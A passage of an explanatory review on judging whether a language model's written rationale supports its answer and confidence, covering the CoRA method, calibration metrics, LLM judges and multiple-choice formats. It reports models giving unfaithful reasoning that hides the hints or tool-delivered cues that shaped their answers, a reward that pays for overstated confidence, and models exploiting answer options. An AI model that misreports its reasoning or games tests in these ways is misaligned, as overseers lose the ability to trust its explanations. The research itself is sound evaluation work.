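# Evaluating whether a model's rationale supports its answer and confidence in open-ended and retrieval tasks

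## What it means for a rationale to support an answer

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When asked a question, it usually gives an answer with some written reasoning, which may be a short explanation or a longer step-by-step working called a chain of thought. It can also indicate how sure it is, either in words or through the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Users rely on the answer, the reasoning and the confidence, though any one of them can be wrong on its own. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis, a fluent argument for it and the words "95% sure" may feel that each confirms the others.

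The *rationale* is the written reasoning a model gives with its answer. The *committed answer* is the model's final answer. *Confidence* is how sure the model is of that answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Rationale support* is how well the rationale, as written, justifies the committed answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored support and confidence side by side on multiple-choice questions and named open-ended and retrieval-heavy tasks as future work. No established method yet covers those tasks from end to end.

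### Five properties, one question

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" It answers "Canberra" and writes, "Australia's federal parliament sits in Canberra, and a country's capital is normally the city where its parliament sits." The answer is right, both statements are true, and together they are a good reason to say Canberra. With small changes to the example, some of these properties would hold and others would not.

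| Committed answer | Rationale | Answer correct? | Statements true? | Supports the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | The federal parliament sits in Canberra, and capitals are normally where parliament sits. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Canberra has an artificial lake, and kangaroos live in the hills around it. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canberra | Canberra is Australia's largest city, and in most countries the largest city is the capital. | Yes | No | Partly |
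| Sydney | The federal parliament sits in Sydney, and capitals are normally where parliament sits. | No | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney is Australia's largest city, and in most countries the largest city is the capital. | No | Yes | Partly |

To judge whether a rationale supports an answer, a reader assumes its statements are true and checks whether they lead to the answer. The statement that Australia's parliament sits in Sydney is false, but anyone who believed it would have good reason to answer that Sydney is the capital. The statements about the lake and the kangaroos are true but don't support the answer.

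The last row is harder to judge because it contains no false statement. A country's largest city usually is its capital, but Australia is an exception. The argument gives some support for Sydney without proving it, so support comes in degrees. A model that is 0.99 confident in Sydney because of this rule of thumb is more confident than its argument justifies. Xiong and colleagues measure this mismatch as *alignment error*, the absolute gap between each answer's confidence and its support score, averaged over all answers.

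The table omits *faithfulness*, which is whether the rationale reflects what actually produced the answer. Reading the rationale can't establish this. Suppose the user had added "I'm fairly sure it's Canberra", and the model would have answered Sydney without that remark. The rationale about parliament would be true and supportive but unfaithful, because the user's remark changed the answer. A faithful rationale can also be worthless as an argument, as the kangaroo rationale would be if a loose association between kangaroos and Canberra had led the model to its answer.

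*Calibration*, the match between confidence and the share of answers that turn out correct, is missing from the table for a different reason, which is that it describes a set of answers rather than a single one. One wrong answer at confidence 0.9 doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model should get about one in ten such answers wrong. A model could also attach 0.6 to every answer, get 60% of them right, and count as perfectly calibrated even if every rationale it wrote was irrelevant to the question.

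### How often the properties separate in practice

Real models produce these mixed cases. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a model picks the correct option, a swallow, with near-perfect confidence, but its rationale includes the false claim that bats lay eggs.

The most carefully labelled counts come from physics. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 2026) collected 237 worked solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. They labelled the final answer and the first false step separately, combining physicists' annotations with a debate between models and a final adjudication. The answer was wrong in 83 solutions, right with no false step in 130, and right despite a false step in 24.

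A false step does not always leave the answer unsupported, as the 24 solutions in that last group show. In eight of them, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model corrected it later. In seven it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic mistake that did not affect the conclusion. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their correct answer. One of those two questions asked, among other things, whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but it argued that an *amplitude* goes down, not the frequency. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

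*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers. The equivalent share in the physics data is about 16% if any false step counts and about 1% if only a failed argument does, so the result depends heavily on whether "flawed" means that a rationale contains an error or that it fails to support its answer. The higher share for the smaller models does not establish a trend, because the models, tasks and scoring all differ.

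Wrong answers with good rationales are also common, at least on tasks that call for judgement. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) tested models on persuasive images and counted a rationale as valid when it fitted both the image and the model's decision. After training on rationales, the models gave valid rationales for between 74% and 81% of their wrong predictions. Without that training, one model, Qwen, gave valid rationales for 66% of its correct predictions and 65% of its incorrect ones, so knowing whether a rationale was valid would barely help a reader guess whether the prediction was correct.

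### Putting numbers on confidence

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration with a simple case: of 100 predictions that each carry confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Since few answers share exactly the same confidence, the usual measure first sorts them into bins. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across those bins:

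$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins, and |*B*ₘ| the number of answers in bin *m*. In that bin, acc is the share of correct answers and conf is the average confidence. The weight |*B*ₘ|/*n* compensates for bins of uneven size (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026), so a nearly empty bin cannot dominate the result.

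The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *C* in each committed answer and its correctness *A*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i - A_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose the model answers five questions about capitals:

| Country | Committed answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared difference |
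|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Canberra | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Japan | Tokyo | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Turkey | Istanbul | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| Canada | Ottawa | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |

Two of the three answers at 0.9 confidence are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.233. One of the two answers at 0.6 is right, a gap of 0.1. ECE is therefore (3/5 × 0.233) + (2/5 × 0.1) = 0.18. The squared differences between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) add up to 1.35, and dividing by the five answers gives a Brier score of 0.27.

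Now change only the confidences. If all five answers carry 0.6, ECE drops to zero, because three of the five are right. Yet the number no longer helps anyone tell Ottawa from Istanbul, and the Brier score barely improves, to 0.24. If instead the three right answers carry 0.8 and the two wrong ones 0.2, ECE rises to 0.20, worse than where it started, while the Brier score falls to 0.04. ECE measures calibration alone, a contrast with the Brier score that *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) draws explicitly. The Brier score also rewards confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. It makes sense to report both. (Five answers are of course far too few for a real ECE.)

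Another form of the Brier score sums the squared errors over every answer option and ranges from 0 to 2. With two options, it is exactly double the version above, so readers need to know which form the researchers used to interpret a published Brier score.

### Judges, entailment and retrieval

A *judge* is a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. Researchers use judges because reading thousands of rationales by hand is slow and expensive. Xiong and colleagues gave their judge the question, the options, the rationale and the committed answer, but withheld the correct answer so that it would grade the argument rather than the conclusion. However, their criteria include factual and computational correctness, so a false statement can lower the support score even when it would justify the answer if it were true. The score therefore combines the second and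 third properties in the Canberra table.

*Entailment* is the relation in which a passage, if true, makes a claim true. A standard dataset of such pairs, which Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, use, includes the sentence "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball." It entails that children are playing. It contradicts the claim that there are ten children playing, and it leaves open whether they are at school, a case the dataset labels neutral. Entailment is stricter than support: the fact that Sydney is the largest city gives some reason to call it the capital, but does not entail it. (Fayyaz and colleagues use "rationale" for words picked out of the input, an older sense of the term.)

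*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means answering with documents fetched for the question and placed in the model's input. For example, a RAG system might fetch an encyclopedia page on Canberra before it answers. A checker can then test whether the page entails each claim in the rationale. This test doesn't establish a claim's *provenance*, which is whether it came from the page or from the model's memory. Like a rationale, a citation can be unfaithful, since the model may cite a page it didn't use.

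### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers kept confusing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The modern insistence on separating the two goes back to this paper, though it did not coin the terms. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's worst case, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and wrongly takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

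Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people cannot see the model's process and can only report whether they find the account convincing. The same applies to a language model judge that sees only the text. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own score, since a rationale may look supportive without reflecting how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider a yes-or-no standard unworkable because every explanation simplifies, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also separates faithfulness from how convincing an explanation is, and adds a third quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone reach their goal.

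Three years later, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran what is now the standard demonstration of this worry in language models. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, they added text to the prompt that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but the written reasoning never mentioned it. The experiment used the same kind of hint as the Canberra example, and many later tests use the same design.

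Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that planted hints are now a less useful test because stronger models follow them less often. A faithful explanation should help an outsider predict what the model will do in a similar case, so they instead asked five other models to make such predictions with and without the explanation. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in prediction. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, explaining that it avoids taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

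Most of the gain in that result comes from information that an outsider could have supplied. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the predictors did almost as well. For the GPT-5 family, they achieved 31.7% of the possible improvement, compared with 35.9% with the model's own explanations. The main tests also used two-way classification, and how to make the same measurement for free text remains an open problem.

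Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed developers' reports up to mid-October 2026 and found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though its more powerful models show improvement.

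Planted cues are also still useful as a test, particularly where information reaches a model indirectly. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) placed a user's preferences either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as emails or notes. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the reasoning included a decision to do so. For all 15 open-weight models, the reasoning included such a decision less often when the preference came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The cues were personal preferences rather than facts, but a RAG system's documents also reach the model from outside the user's message.

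## Scoring confidence and support on multiple-choice questions

CoRA (Confidence-Rationale Alignment) scores a model's responses and trains the model to improve those scores. For each response, the model reads a multiple-choice question, writes a few numbered steps of reasoning and ends with the letter of an option. A judge scores how well the steps support that letter (*Q*), and a program calculates the probability the model put on the letter (*C*). Both numbers run from 0 to 1, and the distance between them is the response's contribution to the alignment error.

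### The support score

The judge rates each rationale on eight axes. Six apply to every question and two depend on the subject.

| Axis | What the judge looks for | Most it can add to *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Format validity | A final answer that a program can read | Nothing, but *Q* is 0 without it |
| Task understanding | Reasoning that addresses the question | 0.150 |
| Evidence grounding | Relevant evidence behind the steps | 0.225 |
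| Inference coherence | Steps that follow from one another | 0.150 |
| Answer bridge | A link from the steps to the chosen option | 0.188 |
| Structure | An orderly layout | 0.038 |
| Correctness in the subject | True medical or scientific facts, or correct computation | 0.125 |
| Application in the subject | Sound use of the facts in the case described, or a correct setup of the quantities | 0.125 |

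The right-hand column combines two layers of weights that Xiong and colleagues publish. The general axes together count for three quarters of the score and the subject axes for one quarter:

$$Q = 0.75\,Q_{\text{gen}} + 0.25\,Q_{\text{task}} - P$$

*P* is a penalty for severe structural failure or unsupported reasoning. Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1. The judge picks a category for each axis, and a program converts it to a number. Xiong and colleagues don't report those numbers or the size of *P*, so another team could follow the procedure but not reproduce the scores exactly.

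A medical rationale that rests on a false fact still gets a *Q* of at least 0.875 if the judge faults only the medical-facts axis. A stricter judge would also mark down evidence grounding, lowering the score further. It would be hard to tell afterwards which happened, because the prompt has the judge return only values, without quoting the passages that earned or lost marks. The judge may receive background facts along with the question, but never the correct answer or an official explanation.

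### The confidence score

To find *C*, the program goes back to the point just before the model wrote its final letter and looks at how likely each letter was to come next:

$$C = \frac{\exp(s_y)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp(s_\ell)}$$

Here *s* is the logarithm of a letter's probability, *y* is the letter the model chose, and the sum runs over all the options. This function, the *softmax*, rescales the letters' probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.882, the other letters a total of 0.018, and text that isn't an option the remaining 0.10, then *C* is 0.882 / 0.900 = 0.98. The calculation needs a fixed list of possible answers, which free-form questions don't have.

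Reading *C* after the rationale also affects its value. If the reasoning ends with "which leaves only option B", then "B" is very likely to come next, however doubtful the reasoning was. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured the effect on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They asked seven models the questions, including the Gemma 2 9B that Xiong and colleagues also used, once requesting only the letter and once requesting reasoning first. Reasoning raised accuracy. It also raised the probability of the chosen option in every model, with a larger increase when the option was wrong.

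Better answers cannot explain all of that rise. When Fu and colleagues kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option both ways, so that accuracy could not differ, ECE still rose for all seven models. It went from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.17 to 0.19 for Gemma. The probability of the chosen letter still carries some information, but its scale is very compressed. It was 94% for one wrong answer that followed coherent but mistaken reasoning, and usually more than 99% after sound reasoning.

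### Three responses and their rewards

As a formula, the alignment error is:

$$E_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|C_i - Q_i|$$

Take three invented responses:

| Response | *C* | *Q* | Correct? | Gap | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.95 | No | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The average gap is 0.22, and nearly all of it comes from response 3, which gives the right answer with a poor argument. Response 2 has the smallest gap of the three, but it would harm a user most because it gives a wrong answer with high confidence and a persuasive rationale. The formula for alignment error doesn't include correctness, so a correct answer with the same confidence and an equally persuasive rationale would get the same score as response 2.

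The reward that CoRA uses in training does take correctness into account. It starts from an alignment score *T*, shown here with the published weights:

$$T = \text{clip}\bigl(0.6Q + 0.4C - 0.6\max(C-Q,0) - 0.4\max(Q-C,0),\ 0,\ 1\bigr)$$

"Clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. *T* is high when support and confidence are both high, and it falls as they separate, faster when confidence is the larger of the two. On its own, *T* would also rank response 2 first, at 0.95, ahead of 0.88 and 0.29. The full reward prevents this by counting *T* only for correct answers:

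$$R = A(1 + 0.2T) - 0.2(1-A)C - 0.1\max(C-Q,0)$$

*A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under these weights, a correct answer scores between 0.9 and 1.2 and a wrong one between −0.3 and 0, so a wrong answer scores below a correct one however good its rationale is.

Training then uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. When all eight are correct, a reward for correctness alone is the same for each, so the model learns nothing from them. CoRA's reward is still higher for the better-supported responses.

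The formula can reward miscalibrated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and its rationale scores 0.95. A calibrated model would report a confidence of 0.6, for an expected reward of 0.632, but a confidence of 0.95 would earn slightly more, 0.638. For a fixed *Q*, when the chance of being right is above 5/9, the expected reward is highest where *C* equals *Q*. Below 5/9, it is highest at the lowest possible confidence. The reward therefore pulls confidence towards the judge's score for the rationale, which improves calibration only if that score tracks correctness.

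*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the Brier score, which rewards calibrated confidence, so that weather forecasters would gain nothing by stating a probability they didn't believe.

### What training changed

Xiong and colleagues tested CoRA on MathQA (mathematical word problems), MedQA (questions from medical licensing exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). They used three open-weight models (Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B Instruct), training each on 200 questions per dataset and testing it on 500 others. They compared CoRA with the untuned model, with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, and with GRPO that rewarded only correct answers. They used GPT-OSS 20B as the judge during training and added Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B for evaluation.

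With Llama as the judge, CoRA had the lowest alignment error in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On the conventional measures its lead was narrower. It had the best Brier score in seven combinations and the lowest ECE in five, and it was more accurate than correctness-only training in five. The gains were most consistent on MathQA, where it had the lowest ECE and alignment error for all three models. (The abstract gives the reduction in alignment error as "up to 26.51%", which doesn't match the results tables, where several reductions exceed 60%.)

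MedQA was harder. These are the results there, as percentages, with Llama as the judge:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | *Q* | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | None | 65.0 | 31.6 | 94.9 | 6.1 |
| | Correctness only | 66.8 | 30.4 | 95.7 | 5.8 |
| | CoRA | 64.6 | 31.9 | 95.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 46.6 | 42.9 | 73.4 | 26.2 |
| | Correctness only | 54.4 | 35.2 | 74.8 | 22.3 |
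| | CoRA | 52.0 | 39.7 | 79.9 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 51.8 | 46.9 | 81.5 | 18.3 |
| | Correctness only | 54.6 | 43.3 | 82.6 | 16.9 |
| | CoRA | 55.6 | 42.2 | 94.5 | 6.0 |

Correctness-only training gave Ministral and Qwen2.5 better accuracy and calibration than CoRA did. It also gave both models a lower alignment error under either of the other two judges, even though its reward ignored rationales. One of those judges, GPT-OSS, had provided the scores that CoRA trained on. Many of these differences are small, though. Ministral's accuracy differed by 2.2 points between the two methods, which is 11 questions out of 500.

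In some cases, the choice of judge affected the alignment error more than training did. For the same responses from the untuned Ministral model on MedQA, the error was 6.1 with Llama as the judge, 11.4 with Qwen 3 and 18.2 with GPT-OSS. CoRA training lowered the error by only 1.0 to 1.3 points with any of the three judges. An alignment error therefore means little unless the judge is named, and errors from different judges aren't comparable.

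### A small alignment error with poor calibration

The untuned Ministral model gets about a third of the MedQA questions wrong, and its ECE of 31.6 shows severe overconfidence. Its alignment error of 6.1 still looks very good, because the model is confident on almost every question and the judge almost always rates its rationale as supportive.

The averages also show that the judge must have rated the wrong answers highly on average. Even if every correct answer had received a perfect *Q* of 1, the wrong ones would need to average at least 0.85 for the overall average to reach 0.949. So response 2 in the invented example, which has high confidence and high support for a wrong answer, is close to Ministral's typical mistake on MedQA.

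For example, training Gemma with CoRA cut its alignment error by two thirds, from 18.3 to 6.0, but accuracy rose by only 3.8 points (19 questions) and ECE fell by about a tenth. *Q* changed most, rising by 13 points. By the same arithmetic as before, *Q* must have averaged at least 0.62 on the wrong answers before training and at least 0.88 afterwards. The judge rated the rationales much more highly after training, even though the model still got 44% of the questions wrong.

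Confidence hardly changed with training. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, which for Gemma gives 0.99 before training and 0.98 after. When *C* is nearly always close to 1, the gap between *C* and *Q* is close to 1 − *Q*. In percentage points, Gemma's 100 − *Q* is 18.5 before training and 5.5 after, almost the same as the reported alignment errors. The alignment error here therefore mostly measures *Q*, rather than how well *C* matches *Q* as intended.

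Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, describe the same problem when comparing the confidence that 30 models stated with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. The two scores can be close simply because both cluster in a narrow range, even if neither is informative about individual answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured separately whether the scores were close, whether they rose and fell together, and whether confidence matched correctness. Models tuned to follow instructions had significantly worse calibration than their base versions, with an average ECE of 0.287 against 0.191, although their two scores were, if anything, slightly more correlated. CoRA's results could easily include a correlation between *C* and *Q*, which would show whether confidence is lower on answers with weak rationales.

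Xiong and colleagues present alignment as a complement to accuracy and calibration, and the MedQA results give a strong reason to use it that way. A low alignment error can mean that a model is confident only when it has good arguments, or that it is always confident and always persuasive.

### Checking the Brier scores

Xiong and colleagues define the Brier score on a scale from 0 to 1, but their reported values don't fit that definition. They report a score of 93.86% for untuned Gemma on MedQA, where it got 48.2% of the questions wrong. Even if Gemma had been completely certain of every answer, their formula would give only 48.2%, because each wrong answer would contribute 1 and each right answer 0.

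Brier's original form, which runs from 0 to 2, fits the reported scores much better. A wrong answer given with complete certainty then contributes 2 instead of 1, so an always-certain Gemma would score 96.4%, just above the reported figure. For untuned Ministral, the same check gives 35% with the stated formula and 70% with Brier's, and the reported value is 65.7%.

The reported scores are therefore almost certainly on the scale from 0 to 2. This does not affect the comparison between training methods, as long as all the scores use the same form. But the CoRA models would look about twice as bad as they are if a reader compared these scores with Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1. Halving the scores gives only an approximate conversion, because these questions have more than two options.

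### Why wrong answers receive high support scores

In medicine, there are many reasonable arguments for wrong diagnoses, so a judge may be right to give a wrong answer a high *Q*. The judge may also be too easily satisfied. Xiong and colleagues do not report *Q* separately for right and wrong answers, and no human rated the rationales, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

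Experiments on similar judges suggest that leniency is a factor. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked ten models to judge whether answers were correct without a reference answer. Two of them, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, were also judges for CoRA. On factual questions from Natural Questions, the model under test answered only 23% correctly. Llama accepted 58% of the wrong answers when it saw the answers alone and 74% when it also saw the reasoning. For Qwen3 32B, the share rose from 75% to 80%.

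Stronger judges made better use of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 29% of the wrong answers without it and 8% with it, but it also rejected 44% of the right answers instead of 9%. Tu and colleagues then edited the reasoning to see what influenced the judges. Inserting true but irrelevant facts, which broke the flow, made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, and using false facts instead strengthened the effect. So both factual errors and how smoothly the text read influenced the judges.

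Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, isolated the effect of the explanation more cleanly by keeping each answer fixed and changing only the accompanying text. Their 14 judges assessed answers to questions about images, again without a reference. On average, a plain justification lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points for wrong answers and 10.7 for right ones. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8 and 11.6 points, respectively. The judges became more willing on average to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong.

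An explanation borrowed from a different question made all 14 judges stricter, so an explanation has to argue for the answer at hand to make judges more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions to the main result, and rejected more wrong answers when those answers came with explanations.

Both studies asked judges whether an answer was correct, which is a slightly different task from judging support, as in CoRA. A judge of support should respond to a good argument. But where the rubric depends on the judge's own knowledge, such as medical facts, a fluent argument may hide an error that the judge would otherwise have caught.

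The wording of a rationale is little help in spotting these errors either. Xiong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was correct from surface features of its rationale, including length, hedging words and repetition. They report the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For Qwen2.5 on MathQA, CoRA raised this probability to 0.741, from 0.592 with correctness-only training. For Ministral, CoRA raised it to 0.846. On MedQA, no model exceeded 0.613 with any training method.

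### Limits and later work

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their study. They recommend comparing the judges' scores with those of expert and non-expert humans. Their training sets were small, and they suggest using larger ones and repeating the runs with different random seeds. The alignment error does not test faithfulness, and all the questions were multiple choice, where a model can sometimes exploit clues in the options.

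No replication or direct extension of CoRA appears to have been published as of early December 2026, but related training methods have. *RL-ARC* (2026) also combines confidence in the reasoning with confidence in the answer, but the model states both itself, and no judge scores the rationale. Its reward uses the Brier score, so overstating confidence does not raise the reward the way it can under CoRA. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers after writing its rationale, to help it decide when not to answer.

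*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) has the design that comes closest to filling the gap in human evidence. It uses the Spanish exam for entry to specialist medical training, including 123 questions for which physicians had written commentaries on at least two of the options. A judge compares the model's reason for accepting or rejecting an option with the physician's and labels it the same, different but valid, or wrong. Unlike CoRA's judge, this one sees the correct answer. The study then counts the questions that a model answered correctly while rejecting at least one other option for a wrong reason. It compares the model's confidence on those questions with its confidence where all its reasons for rejecting options were sound.

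## Choosing the question format: what answer options hide

CoRA's results all come from multiple-choice questions, which make up a small part of what people ask language models. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a count of real ChatGPT conversations in which 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice.

An open question requires the model to produce an answer, while a multiple-choice question only requires it to distinguish the right answer from a few wrong ones it is given. The model can rule options out or try each in turn, and the option-label formula divides its confidence among options that always include the right one.

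### One question asked both ways

Consider the question "A coat costs £60 after a 20% reduction. What did it cost before?" The answer is £75. The multiple-choice version offers £48, £70, £75 and £80. A small model might write any of these invented rationales:

| Options shown? | Rationale | Committed answer | Supports the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 20% of £60 is £12, so the coat cost £72. | £72 | No |
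| No | The sale price is 80% of the old price, and 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75. | £75 | Yes |
| Yes | Taking 20% off £75 leaves £60. | £75 | Yes |
| Yes | £48 is less than £60, 20% off £70 leaves £56, and 20% off £80 leaves £64. | £75 | Only if one of the four options must be right |

In the third rationale, the model works backwards from an option. The argument is sound because only one starting price gives £60, but it shows only that the model can check a price, not that it can find one.

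The last rationale works by elimination and never mentions £75. Its three true statements support £75 only if one of the options has to be right. The multiple-choice format guarantees that, but the open question does not, so £72 is still possible there. A judge given the options, as in CoRA, could fairly give this rationale a high score that would not carry over to the open question.

The answer options can also help a model correct a mistake. A model that calculates £72 and finds no such option has evidence that it went wrong. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) observed that models typically solved the problem first, and if their answer was not listed, they tried again or assessed the options one by one.

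The answer options also affect confidence. Suppose that on the open question the model gives £72 a probability of 0.60, £75 a probability of 0.30, and all other answers a total of 0.10. The multiple-choice version leaves out £72. If the other three options have a combined probability of 0.01 and the proportions stay the same, the option-label formula gives £75 a confidence of 0.30 / 0.31 ≈ 0.97, even though the model is no better at percentages than before.

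### What the options give away on their own

*Choices-only accuracy* is a model's accuracy when it sees the answer options but not the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the right option this way, then tested it on questions left out of training.

| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
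|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The last column adjusts for the number of options, using a formula from Raman and colleagues. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question where MMLU has four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. These were meant to make the test harder, but they also made the right answers easier to spot without the question. GoldenSwag is a subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, selected to remove such clues. The trained model scored 87% on HellaSwag and higher on GoldenSwag.

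These figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model uses in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3 4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Raman and colleagues also tested models without special training and found that most could exploit MMLU-Pro less than MMLU. Extra options can therefore make guessing harder for an ordinary model while adding patterns that a specially trained one can find.

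### How much models gain from seeing the options

To measure what models do with the options when they also have the question, Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. They varied whether a model saw the options before reasoning, after reasoning or not at all, and sometimes replaced an option with "none of the above". They define *exploitation* as the accuracy a model gains from the options beyond what random guessing would add:

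$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

Here *k* is the number of options, $A_{MC}$ is accuracy when the model sees them before reasoning, and $A_{FT}$ is accuracy in free text.

If a model gets 90% of four-option questions right but only 60% of the same questions in free text, its exploitation is (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70 with the options. This one scored 0.90, so guessing doesn't explain 20 of its correct answers per 100 questions.

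Models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher with the options than without, and nearly every model still gained after allowing for guessing. Reasoning models, trained to write long working before they answer, generally exploited the options most. Choosing the option nearest to a wrong free-text answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

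*E* cannot be large for a model that does well in free text. OpenAI's o3 scored 77% in free text, so even a perfect score on four-option questions would give an *E* of only 0.17. *E* also depends on the free-text grader. Raman and colleagues used a program that compares numbers and formulas, and they left out questions whose reference answers it could not read. Any correct answer that such a program rejects lowers $A_{FT}$ and makes exploitation look larger.

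*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of elimination without using free text. It pools the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and asks the model to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answers should score just as well, but one that relies on ruling out three weak options must now also rule out plausible answers to the other questions.

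On QuALITY, a reading test, pooling lowered accuracy by 0.03 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 0.24 for Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b. The length of the list did not cause the drop. When Eltahir and colleagues filled the list with answers from unrelated passages instead, every text model did at least as well as on the original questions.

Weak models benefited most from elimination in Eltahir and colleagues' experiment, whereas Raman and colleagues found the most exploitation among reasoning models. The results are compatible, because Eltahir and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level. The three reasoning models with the most exploitation in Raman and colleagues' earlier study were also small, with fewer than 14 billion parameters.

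### Showing the options after the reasoning

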